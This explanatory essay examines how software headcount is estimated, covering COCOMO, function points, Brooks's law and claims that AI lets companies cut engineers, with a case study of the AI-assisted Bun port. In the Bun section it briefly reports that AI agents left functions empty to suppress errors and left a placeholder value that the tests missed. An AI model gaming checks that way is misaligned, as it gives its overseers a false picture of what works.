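# How Many Engineers Software Needs: Measuring Effort, Output and the Effect of AI on Headcount

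## What it means for a product to need a certain number of engineers

Software engineers write and maintain the programs that run websites, phones, banks and machinery. The United States had about 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, according to *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026). Managers have long had to estimate how many engineers a product needs so that they can set budgets and promise dates. The question drew public attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI systems now write code on request, and coding agents write, run and correct it over many steps with little supervision. Several companies have said that these tools let them build the same software with fewer people. Checking such claims requires a measure of what engineers produce, a measure of the work they put in, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI,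 all of which are weak for software.

### How a change gets into a program

A program is text, called code, that a computer can carry out. In a large product, many engineers change the same code in the same week, so companies follow a fairly standard process for adding changes.

Managers, designers and engineers first pick an idea from a waiting list (the backlog) and work out exactly what the software should do, including in awkward cases. An engineer then writes the code on a separate copy of the codebase and saves the work in commits, which are sets of changes with descriptions. When the change is ready, the engineer opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to accept the commits into the main codebase. Automated tests run on the code, and in code review another engineer reads it, asks for corrections and approves it. The accepted code then reaches users in a release.

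Software needs maintenance after release because it relies on components that other people write and change. In *There's no such thing as 'developer ROI'*, Miao gives the example of a small update to a programming language that breaks the component that draws a product's graphs, so that changing the colours of a pie chart becomes a hard job. Engineers also have to be on call to respond to alerts when a service fails. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, gives five minutes as a typical response time for a service that users see directly. A service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. Google's engineers spend six hours on average finding the cause of an incident, repairing it and writing up what went wrong.

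Writing code is a smaller part of the work than outsiders tend to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) quotes a 2019 paper that put it at 9% to 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers at Microsoft, coding took about 11% of the week, slightly less than meetings and communication. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) put it at 29%, with 17% for meetings, 14% for debugging (finding and fixing faults) and 10% for running tests. Review took a median of about three hours a week among the 100 respondents to *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025). The survey figures are respondents' own estimates, and the surveys divide up the week differently, so the gap between 11% and 29% may be due as much to the questionnaires as to differences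 between the jobs.

The shares matter because AI has changed the writing stage most. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, a figure repeated in *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first* (Collie, 2026). This does not mean that AI does 75% of the engineering.

### One headline, from backlog to revenue

In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements by joining the first line of text to the title. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, Bing's staff gave the idea a low priority, and it sat in the backlog for more than six months. Then a developer noticed how easy it would be to code and spent a few days on it. Bing showed the new layout to randomly chosen users and the old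 layout to the rest. Within hours an alarm went off because revenue looked too high to be real. The increase was real, and the change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

Four terms help describe this change. Headcount is the number of people a company employs, and it was the same before and after the change. Effort is the working time people put in, usually counted in person-months; here it was a few days. Output is what the work produces, here one altered layout, which would count for almost nothing if measured in lines of code. Outcome is what the output achieves for users or the business, here more clicks on advertisements and more revenue. Beck and Orosz, two engineers who write about managing software, use nearly the same terms, but they limit "outcome" to the change in users' behaviour and call the resulting value to the company "impact".

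None of these quantities reliably predicts the next. Goedecke describes engineers spending six months on a feature that the company rightly cancels before release, so their effort produces no visible output. It is even more common for output to produce no useful outcome. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they targeted, and Bing spent two years and over $25 million on linking search to social networks before giving up. Beck and Orosz also point out that effort is easy to measure but easy to fake, and that nobody can tell how much each engineer contributed to profit, which is hard to fake.

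### Three meanings of "need"

A manager who says a product needs forty engineers may mean the fewest people who can keep it running, the number who can finish the planned work by a deadline, or the number beyond which another engineer would cost more than they bring in.

Google's on-call rules illustrate the operating minimum, the fewest engineers who can keep an existing product running. Google assumes two engineers are on call at every hour and lets nobody spend more than a quarter of their time on call. Two divided by a quarter is eight, so a team at a single site needs at least eight engineers. A team split between two distant sites, which spares everyone night shifts, needs about six at each. These figures are for one demanding service, and a large company runs many. A company could also choose looser rules. If it kept one engineer on call at a time and let each spend half their time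 on call, it could manage with two, but repairs would be slow and staff would be tired.

Maintenance makes the minimum number of engineers harder to determine. Miao treats it as a carrying cost. A company can skip one update without much harm, but skipping too many puts its whole revenue at risk. No one can say in advance how many is too many, because outsiders decide when to change the components the product relies on. The minimum therefore depends on how long the product has to last and how much risk its owner will accept. WhatsApp had 32 engineers when Facebook bought it for $19 billion, but Miao reckons that defence software, with its layers of safeguards, would take thousands.

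Dividing sixty person-months of work by a twelve-month deadline gives five engineers, but the sixty is a guess and engineers are not interchangeable. In Miao's illustration, a task that takes a junior engineer two weeks takes one senior engineer a few hours and another, equally senior but with the wrong skills, three days. A company's stated need is also partly the result of a negotiation. In Bernhardsson's account, *Headcount goals, feature factories, and when to hire those mythical 10x people*, the head of technology compares the work wanted with the engineers available, negotiates with the head of finance, and gets a number and a salary range to divide among the managers below.

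The break-even headcount explains very large teams. In *I could do that in a weekend!*, an essay on why outsiders think software companies are bloated, Luu argues that a company should keep adding engineers who make a system faster or cheaper to run until the next one would cost as much as they would bring in through revenue and savings. Luu thinks this point comes at a much larger headcount than most people realise, and applies the same reasoning to features and sales staff.

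Larger companies can justify hiring more engineers. A company writes an improvement once and every user gets it, so the value of the improvement grows with the business while the cost of writing it hardly rises. For a company with annual sales of $10 million, raising revenue by 0.1% is worth $10,000 a year, which is too little to justify paying an engineer for a year to find the improvement. For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, the same increase is worth $10 million a year, which is enough to pay for a team.

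In 2012, making Bing's pages 10 milliseconds faster brought in enough to cover an engineer's full cost for a year. By 2015, revenue had grown so much that four milliseconds was enough. Several hundred people worked on the relevance of Bing's search results, aiming to raise a single measure by 2% a year. Twitter employed specialists in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which surprised many people in the industry. But Luu points out in *The value of in-house expertise* that one discovery that permanently lowered computing costs by 0.5% would pay for that team in perpetuity. The team made many such discoveries.

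Most of this work is unnecessary in the operating sense. A search engine that could not split Chinese sentences into words or match different ways of writing a date would still run, but it would earn less.

These examples show that a large team can be rational, but not that any particular team is. They are also mostly successes. Bing ran over 10,000 experiments a year, but found a simple change as profitable as the longer headline only once every few years. Break-even depends on how much the last engineer hired brings in, which is much harder to observe than the year's best result. Kuhn, who also stresses the work that users never see, thinks software companies often hire too many people, who then work on silly things. Luu also sees waste everywhere, but thinks outsiders usually look for it in the wrong places.

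The gap between the operating minimum and the break-even headcount makes a cut hard to judge. A company can dismiss a large share of its engineers and the product will keep working, with or without AI, as long as enough people remain to operate it. Any harm comes from improvements the company never makes, and it may take years to show.

### The arithmetic of a cut

If a company wants output Q in a year and each engineer produces A in that time, it needs N = Q/A engineers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) uses the same identity for cotton mill workers. If A rises by a fraction g and Q stays the same, the company needs N/(1+g) engineers, so headcount can fall by a fraction g/(1+g).

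A 25% gain therefore permits a cut of 20%, not 25%. In general, a cut of x needs a gain of x/(1−x), which rises steeply as x grows. A 40% cut needs a 67% gain. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Meta's executives explored cuts of up to 60% for many of the company's teams. A 60% cut needs a 150% gain.

If the amount of output wanted also changes by a fraction q, the new headcount is N(1+q)/(1+g). The table shows the change in headcount for three values of q.

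| Gain in output per engineer | Wanted output unchanged | Wanted output up 25% | Wanted output down 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | +25% | −15% |
| 10% | −9% | +14% | −23% |
| 25% | −20% | 0% | −32% |
| 50% | −33% | −17% | −43% |
| 67% | −40% | −25% | −49% |
| 100% | −50% | −38% | −58% |
| 150% | −60% | −50% | −66% |

The gain has to apply to the whole job, and this is where the time shares come back in. Bernhardsson imagines an engineer who loses half the day to overhead that comes with every task. A colleague who does the real work twice as fast, but has the same overhead, finishes only a third more. In general, if a share c of the effort stays as it was and the rest goes k times faster, output rises by a factor of 1/(c + (1−c)/k). (Bernhardsson's printed formula has the two shares the wrong way round, which makes no difference when both are a half.)

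If k grows without limit, AI does its part of the work instantly. Output per engineer then rises to 1/c, and the permitted cut is 1 − c, the share of effort that AI has removed. On the Microsoft survey's figures, instant coding would allow a cut of 11%. On the figures from the 21 developers, it would allow 29%, or 53% if debugging and running tests also took no time. A 60% cut would need AI to take over some of the meetings or other work too. These estimates are rough because they assume that AI creates no new work, such as checking its output, and that the remaining time is just as productive as before.

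### When the amount wanted changes

Cheaper software may lead people to want more of it. In *Programming Deflation*, Beck notes that economics offers two contradictory predictions: there will be fewer programmers because machines replace labour, or more because programs that were once too expensive become worth writing. Economists call the second possibility the Jevons paradox. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Giving more tools to software engineers*, contrasts software with nappies. If every nappy factory becomes 10% more productive, some factories close, because parents do not buy 10% more nappies. But if software that took 1,000 hours to write takes 100, a dentist's practice gets an online booking system that it would never have paid for at the old price.

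Whether a productivity gain raises or lowers employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. In Bessen's model, competition lowers prices in line with productivity, so employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the earlier example of a 25% productivity gain, the price falls by 20%. Headcount then falls by about 11% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by about 12% if it is 1.5.

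Demand elasticity can change over an industry's life. During the nineteenth century, output per American cotton worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Later, most people had the cloth they wanted, and the number of production workers in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign trade. Software has so far resembled early cotton. Bessen estimates that output per developer in the United States grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025 while real software output grew by about 9.3%, which leaves room for roughly 3% more developers each year. Bessen notes that the series is short, and it ends before the coding agents of 2026.

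Elastic demand is also not enough by itself. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds the condition that technology must not easily substitute for the people. Narayanan and Kapoor think software meets both conditions, because engineers still decide what to build and are accountable for what they deliver. The second condition seems more fragile, since it could fail as models improve even if demand for software stays strong. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether demand will outrun the fall in costs. An elasticity for the whole industry is also weak evidence about any one company, whose customers may want nothing more from its product.

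Wanted output can also shrink, sometimes without an announcement. Suppose that 70 of a company's 100 engineers build features and 30 do maintenance. If the company halves its maintenance, it can dismiss 15 people and release as many features as before, with no gain in productivity. This case is the top row of the table's last column. In the next quarter's figures, it would look like a 15% cut made possible by better tools. The reduced maintenance would later lead to outages, security holes and slower changes.

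### What a claim about AI has to establish

A company that says AI let it cut engineers is claiming, among other things, that its output stayed constant. That output has to include reliability, maintenance and the range of products as well as the number of new features.

It is also claiming that output per engineer rose. The share of code that AI writes does not show this. A fall in headcount alone does not show it either, because contractors may have taken over some of the work. If the remaining staff are working longer hours, output per engineer may rise while output per hour does not.

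Showing that AI caused a rise in output per developer requires an estimate of how much it would have risen without AI. Some growth would be expected anyway. By Bessen's figures, output per developer was already growing by 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022, through better tools, cloud computing and open-source software.

Snap's layoffs of April 2026 raise doubts on all three points. The company dismissed about 1,000 people, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said that it generated 65% of new code. But 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division and covered many different roles, so those cuts look more like Snap scaling back one product than building the same product with fewer people. The 65% figure measures how much of the new code AI wrote, not how much more each engineer delivered. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had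 been campaigning for cost cuts at Snap, whose shares had fallen by over 30% that year. AI may still have contributed to the layoffs, but that pressure could have caused them without it.

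## Lines of code, function points and cost models

The formula N = Q/A needs a number for output, and the easiest number to get from a program is its length, because a script can count the lines in seconds. Lines of code therefore appear in both the cost models of the 1980s and AI companies' announcements of 2026.

### What a line of code counts

A programmer can write "if the basket is empty, stop" on one line or spread it over four, and the program does the same thing. Cost analysts therefore distinguish physical lines, as they appear on the screen, from logical lines, which are complete instructions however the programmer lays them out. Counts of the same program can differ a good deal depending on which kind of line is counted. The US Air Force's cost analysis agency has separate categories for logical, physical and total lines (AFCAA, 2012).

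The next difficulty is deciding which lines to count. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which documents a well-known cost model, aims to measure "the amount of intellectual work put into program development". It leaves out bought-in software and standard libraries. Code that the team copies and modifies counts as a fraction of new code, depending on how much of the design, code and testing changes. Code reused unchanged still cost about 5% as much as new code in a NASA analysis of nearly three thousand modules, because someone has to find it and check that it fits. If engineers use a tool that generates code from short instructions, the manual counts the instructions but not the generated code.

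Line counts are also misleading when good work makes a program shorter. Suppose an engineer finds the same 500 lines copied into six places and replaces them with one shared version. The program does what it did before, but the next engineer has 2,500 fewer lines to read and can fix a mistake in one place instead of six. Less reading matters because understanding existing code takes up 47% of maintenance effort, by one estimate in the manual. A count of net lines would put the first engineer's output at minus 2,500. The manual's rule for maintenance counts added and modified lines but not deleted ones, so it would count very little of this work.

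Capers Jones, a consultant who collected data on software projects for decades, argued that measuring productivity in lines per person penalises more expressive languages, in which one line does more. His 1996 conversion table, which the manual reprints, equates one function point (a unit of functionality, defined in the next part) with 128 lines of C or 53 lines of Java. A program of 100 function points would need 12,800 lines of C or 5,300 lines of Java. If, in either language, programmers write 1,000 lines a month and design, documentation and acceptance tests take another 10 person-months, the C version takes 22.8 person-months and the Java version 15.3. The C team would still appear more productive, at about 560 lines per person-month compared with about 350 for the Java team.

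The C team spends 22.8 person-months on the program and produces 561 lines per person-month. The Java team builds the same program in 15.3 person-months, a third less effort, but produces only 346 lines per person-month. Measured by lines, the C team looks 62% more productive. This distortion arises because both teams also have 10 person-months of other work, which the Java team spreads over fewer lines.

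*Understanding Software Productivity*, a survey of productivity studies, reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field. The choice of indicator can make a modest change in tools look like a 300% improvement over five years, or a major change look like hardly any improvement.

### Function points

Allan Albrecht of IBM published an alternative in 1979, according to InformIT's *Function Points*. It measures a program by what its users can see it do. Albrecht's 1983 draft guideline, *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, gives several reasons for using it. The count doesn't depend on the programming language. An analyst can make it as soon as the external design is complete, before anyone writes code, and a customer with no technical training can check it.

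The analyst counts five kinds of items: data the system keeps, data it shares with other systems, inputs, outputs, and inquiries (questions that get an immediate answer). The analyst rates each item simple, average or complex, mostly by how many data fields and files it involves, and each rating has a weight. If every item is simple, the analyst might score a dentist's online booking system as follows.

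| Kind of item | In the booking system | Number | Weight | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal file | patients, dentists, appointments | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| File shared with another system | an insurer's list of members | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Input | register, book, change, cancel | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Output | daily schedule, monthly accounts | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Inquiry | free times, a patient's bookings | 2 | 3 | 6 |
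| Total | | | | 52 |

If every item were complex, the total would be 105. Albrecht then adjusts the total by up to 35% in either direction, based on 14 characteristics of the whole application, such as its transaction rate and how easy it has to be to install.

By 1983, 17 IBM sites had measured 191 projects this way. The projects totaled 137,000 function points and took 830 work-years, or about 165 points per person per year. At that rate, one person would finish the dentist's system in about four months.

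Function points leave out most of what happens between the input and the output. Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, consider them a good match for business applications, whose internal logic tends to be simple, but a worse one for scientific software and real-time control. A weather model, for example, may have few inputs and outputs but a great deal of mathematics. Function points also miss much of the work that justifies large teams. When Bing's engineers made its pages 10 milliseconds faster, they added no functions for users, and performance enters Albrecht's count only as one of the 14 adjustments. Counting also requires someone who understands the design, so a company can't count its whole codebase quickly.

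### COCOMO: from size to people

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, in 1981. It turns the size of a planned program into effort, calendar time and an average number of staff. The 2000 version, COCOMO II, has this equation for effort in person-months:

PM = A × Size^E × (EM₁ × EM₂ × … × EMₙ)

Size is measured in thousands of lines of new code, or the equivalent in modified code. An analyst who has only function points first converts them into lines with a table like Jones's. The constant A is 2.94, which the model's developers obtained by fitting the equation to 161 completed projects.

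The EM terms are effort multipliers, each equal to 1 for an ordinary project. The multiplier for reliability, for example, is 0.82 if a failure would be a slight inconvenience and 1.26 if it would put lives at risk. The most detailed form of the model has 17 multipliers, one of which covers a compressed or extended schedule.

The exponent E determines how effort grows with size:

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

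The scale factors cover how familiar the kind of product is, how flexible the requirements are, how far the team has settled the architecture and its risks, how well the people involved work together, and how mature the company's processes are. Poor ratings raise E. When E is above 1, effort grows faster than size. The manual says this happens mainly because a larger project has more people who need to communicate and more parts that have to fit together.

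A second equation gives the calendar time in months:

TDEV = 3.67 × PM^F, where F = 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91)

A project of 100,000 lines with nominal ratings throughout has scale factors of 3.72, 3.04, 4.24, 3.29 and 4.68. These add up to 18.97, so E is 1.0997. Softstar Systems, which sells software based on the model, gives the same exponent. Raising 100 to that power gives about 158, and multiplying by 2.94 gives an effort of 465 person-months. F is about 0.318, which gives a schedule of 25.9 months. Dividing effort by time gives an average staff of 18.

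The same calculation for other sizes gives this:

| Lines of code | Person-months | Calendar months | Average staff | Lines per person-month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 37 | 12 | 3 | 270 |
| 100,000 | 465 | 26 | 18 | 215 |
| 200,000 | 997 | 33 | 30 | 201 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,854 | 58 | 101 | 171 |

Doubling the program from 100,000 to 200,000 lines multiplies the effort by 2.14. The project also takes seven months longer, so the staff rises from 18 to 30 rather than to the 38 it would need on the original schedule.

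The result depends heavily on the exponent. The manual's example, an average project of 100,000 lines, uses an E of 1.15, which gives 587 person-months and about 20 people. With the multipliers unchanged, the estimate for the same program is 194 person-months if every scale factor has the best rating and 832 if every one has the worst.

COCOMO's estimate of 18 people is the average staff needed to finish a new program on a normal schedule, so "need" here means what it takes to meet a deadline. The equation doesn't give the operating minimum or the break-even headcount.

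The model also assumes that effort depends on lines of code, so switching to a more expressive language shrinks the estimate for design and documentation as well as for coding. Jones's argument casts doubt on this assumption. The dentist's 52 function points convert to about 2,760 lines of Java or 6,660 lines of C, for which the nominal equation gives 9 and 24 person-months respectively. Both estimates are well above the four months that IBM's average implies.

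### How accurate the models have been

*An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (Kemerer, 1986) tested four popular models, including COCOMO and one based on function points, on 15 finished projects from a consulting firm. Most were business systems written in COBOL, and the projects averaged about 200,000 lines. The average gap between estimated and actual effort, as a percentage of actual effort, ranged from 85% for the best model to 772% for the worst. Many of the individual errors were between 500% and 600%.

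An underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100% on this measure, so any larger error is an overestimate. If a job took ten people, an error of 500% means the model predicted sixty. The models made these errors even though Kemerer gave them the sizes of finished programs, which a manager would have to guess at the start of a project.

The models did much better once Kemerer adjusted them to the firm's own records, and the best one then explained 88% of the variation in effort. So size is related to effort within a firm that builds one kind of software in a settled way, but the ratio between them doesn't carry over to other firms. Kemerer also concluded that the models captured the causes of productivity poorly.

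COCOMO II has a better record, but on an easier test, because it was evaluated on the same 161 projects its developers used to derive its constants. Boehm and Valerdi report that its effort estimates fall within 30% of the actual figure 75% of the time, or 80% with local calibration. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, objects that fitting 23 parameters to 161 projects is overfitting, which means the model matches chance features of its sample and predicts new cases less well. The 1981 version used 17 inputs and only 63 projects.

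Even on the favourable figure, one estimate in four is off by more than 30%. For the nominal project, an estimate of 18 people would still be within 30% if the work actually required 14 or 25. If an AI tool raised output per engineer by 25%, the project would need 20% fewer people, about 14 instead of 18, which is within the model's ordinary error. COCOMO therefore can't show whether one project needed fewer people because of AI, unless the effect is very large.

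Changes in working methods add to the error. Boehm and Valerdi explain that software projects don't keep behaving in the same way, so estimates did not keep improving as data accumulated. Boehm had once expected that they would, as astronomers' predictions did. When teams began to build programs from reusable components, their productivity rose and so did the models' errors, until researchers recalibrated the models. Coding agents are a larger change than reusable components, and the constants of 2000 come from projects in which people wrote the code.

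### The Bun port

Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and includes tools for developing it. It has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Programmers had to release memory by hand in the Zig version, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes.

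*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Bun was translated from Zig to Rust using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. The first full version didn't compile, so Claude worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

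Sumner spent most of the time reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when they went wrong. At one point they were leaving functions empty to get rid of errors. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all the supported systems, and Sumner merged the change, which added about a million lines.

The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. The simplest equation in the 1981 COCOMO model, with the constants for small teams doing familiar work, estimates effort in person-months as 2.4 × KLOC^1.05, where KLOC is thousands of lines of code. That gives about 1,760 person-months, or 147 years of one person's time. Sumner himself put in at most about one person-month, because even 11 days at 14 hours a day is 154 hours, and COCOMO II counts 152 hours as a person-month. On these figures, the gain would be more than a thousandfold.

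That comparison is badly unfair to the human engineers. COCOMO estimates the work of designing a new product, building it and testing it. Sumner's agents had a finished design in front of them, file by file, and a test suite that makes over a million separate checks. The suite was in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked on the new version as it stood. People had spent years on the design and the tests, and none of that effort is in the 11 days. Other baselines give much smaller gains:

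| Baseline for the same work without AI agents | Person-months |
| --- | --- |
| COCOMO II, nominal ratings, as a new product | 2,950 |
| Basic COCOMO (1981), as a new product | 1,760 |
| COCOMO II's default rate for automatic translation, 2,400 statements a month | 223 |
| Sumner's estimate: three engineers who know the code, for about a year | 36 |

The translation rate is little more than a guess for Bun, because it comes from a single 1991 case study in which a tool converted some 13,000 COBOL statements. Sumner's estimate is the most relevant, since it concerns this codebase and this task, but it is one person's judgement, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model. On the other hand, rewrites usually overrun. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes nine-month plans that end up taking two years or more. It seems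 fair to say that the rewrite took roughly thirty to seventy times less human working time. The basic COCOMO baseline makes the gain look about fifty times larger than Sumner's does.

The ratio is smaller still when measured in money. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, which Gergely compares to a year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company. Three such salaries would total about $495,000, so the computing would have cost about a third as much, not counting Sumner's pay.

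Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, disputes the quality of the result in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch errors in a million new lines that no human had reviewed, when it had missed so many bugs in the old code. He also argues that Bun could have removed those bugs by assigning engineers to fix them, and that the work that made the new version smaller had nothing to do with Rust.

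The first objection has some merit. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,000, few enough for real projects to hit the limit. But Sumner did read much of the code, and the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. It also works in practice. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected the released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the Rust version of Bun inside it. Claude Code has millions of users, who would probably have noticed a badly broken port within weeks.

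One engineer did in 11 days what would have taken a small team many months, and the result was good enough for wide use. Gergely says repeating this requires an engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on computing without knowing how it will turn out. Few products have such thorough tests, but for those that do, line counts no longer predict how many people a translation needs.

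Sumner says that without AI the team would never have attempted the port and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The amount of output Bun wanted rose along with output per engineer, so the gain didn't by itself reduce the number of engineers it needed.

Bun's port from Zig to Rust also shows how widely the size measures can differ. The Rust version had about 780,000 lines by July, compared with 535,496 in Zig. The counts may treat comments differently, but taken at face value they would raise COCOMO II's estimate for rebuilding Bun by half, even though the product does the same things. Albrecht's method would give the port almost no function points, because users got the same functions as before. Sumner's output was therefore over 90,000 lines a day but close to zero in function points. Neither measure captures the actual benefit, which was fewer crashes and lower memory use.

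### The share of code that AI writes

Google's 75% and Snap's 65% are the shares of new code written by AI, and they don't show whether the total amount of code has changed. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 80 lines and the engineer writes 20, AI's share is 80% and the total is still 100 lines. If AI writes 380 lines and the engineer writes 20, AI's share is 95% and the total has quadrupled.

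The share also depends on what the company counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. Anthropic's leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code merged for production use. The 80% is also conservative because the system for attributing lines has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from older code generators rather than people. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code.

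Anthropic also gives the total, which makes its data more useful than most. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, once models could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

The company adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality. It still considers the figure a sign of acceleration, because its engineers aren't rewarded for writing more lines and the rise fits their own impressions. In a March 2026 poll, research staff put their gain at about four times.

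The argument about rewards is reasonable but limited. Four flat years followed by a rise when the tools changed are also fairly good evidence that AI caused the increase in lines. They are weaker evidence about output, because code can get longer without anyone padding it on purpose. If Claude used 50% more lines than a person for the same functionality, eight times as many lines would provide about 5.3 times as much functionality. A few large translations like Bun's could also raise the average considerably.

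When code takes less effort to produce, people also choose to write different things. Anthropic's staff now build exploratory tools and do clean-up work that they used to put off. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but, as with Bun, nobody would have done the work by hand, so the estimate doesn't represent four years of salary saved.

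COCOMO II's rule for code generators would count an engineer's instructions to Claude but not the code Claude wrote in response. This would undercount the work, because somebody still has to check the code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. But the rule follows from the manual's aim of measuring intellectual work. The older use of line counts depended on people writing the lines, since a long program was then evidence that many people had worked on it, or a few people for a long time.

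Taken literally, an eightfold gain in output per engineer would let a company cut 87.5% of its engineers and still produce as much. Anthropic doesn't propose such a cut, but in the same essay it describes companies with 100 staff as increasingly able to match the output of companies with 1,000. Its line counts can't support that tenfold gain, which is larger than the rise in lines that the company already considers an overstatement.

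## Studies of team size and of differences between programmers

Output per engineer, A, tends to change as a team grows, and people doing the same job produce very different amounts. This makes the formula N = Q/A harder to use than it would be if A were constant.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which became known as Brooks's law. His reasons were that newcomers need training, some work can't be divided, and larger teams spend more time communicating.

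Suppose ten engineers have 20 person-months of work left, so they should finish in two months. Their manager adds five newcomers, who need two months to become useful and each take up half of an experienced engineer's time until then. For those two months the team does the work of 7.5 people and completes 15 person-months. All 15 engineers then need another ten days to finish, so adding the newcomers has delayed the project. If 100 person-months of work had been left, the same five newcomers would have cut the remaining time from ten months to under eight. The word "late" matters because adding people speeds up a project only if enough work remains to make up for the time spent training them.

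Some tasks also have to happen in order. Nobody can test a component before someone has written it. Brooks compared this to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

The third reason is communication. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. If every pair talks for half an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours, the time left for other work is as follows.

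| Team size | Pairs | Hours each person spends talking | Hours left for the whole team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 190 |
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 24.5 | 775 |

Going from 10 people to 50 multiplies the payroll by five but the working hours by only 2.2. Total working hours peak at 820, with 40 or 41 people, so a team of 50 would get more done if it were cut to 40.

Real teams avoid most of this by dividing the system into modules, parts that work together through a few agreed connections. An engineer can then change one module without knowing how the others work inside. If the 50 people form ten teams of five, and one person from each team talks to the other nine representatives, the number of pairs falls from 1,225 to 145. That leaves 1,855 hours for other work instead of 775. The saving lasts only as long as the module boundaries suit the work, because a change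 that affects five modules requires five teams to coordinate.

The formula n(n−1)/2 gives the number of possible conversations between pairs in a team of n people, not the number that take place. Adams, Capiluppi and Boldyreff (2009) found three stages in how coordination changed with team size in open-source projects. Teams of fewer than ten all needed a similar amount. Above that, coordination grew more slowly than the team, probably because people had split into modular groups. Beyond a critical size, it grew faster than the team. COCOMO's exponent makes effort rise faster than program size, which is a much milder version of the same idea.

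### Output per person in larger teams

In psychology, the Ringelmann effect is a fall in output per person as a group grows. It is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found that workers pulling together on a rope each pulled less hard in a larger group. He thought the main cause was poor coordination, but people may also make less effort when nobody can see their individual contribution.

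The Ringelmann effect is a weaker claim than Brooks's law. If a team doubles and output per person falls by 20%, total output still rises by 60%. The larger team finishes sooner but costs more per unit of work.

Most studies of companies have found that output per person falls to some extent as teams grow, according to the review in Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*. Maxwell, Van Wassenhove and Dutta found that productivity fell significantly with team size in 99 projects of the European Space Agency. Comstock, Jiang and Davies, with data on more than 4,000 industrial projects, concluded that doubling a team does not halve the time a project takes. However, Banker and Slaughter found economies of scale in maintenance, where engineers can deal with several requests at once. Managers also give the hardest projects to the largest teams, so some of the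 fall in output per person in company data may be due to the difficulty of the projects.

### The dispute over open-source projects

Open-source projects keep a public record of every commit, so researchers can study many teams at once. Two groups at ETH Zurich studied these records and reached opposite conclusions.

In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) divided the history of 164 projects into five-day windows and compared the number of active developers in each window with their output. On average, output rose as the 4/3 power of the number of active developers, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much.

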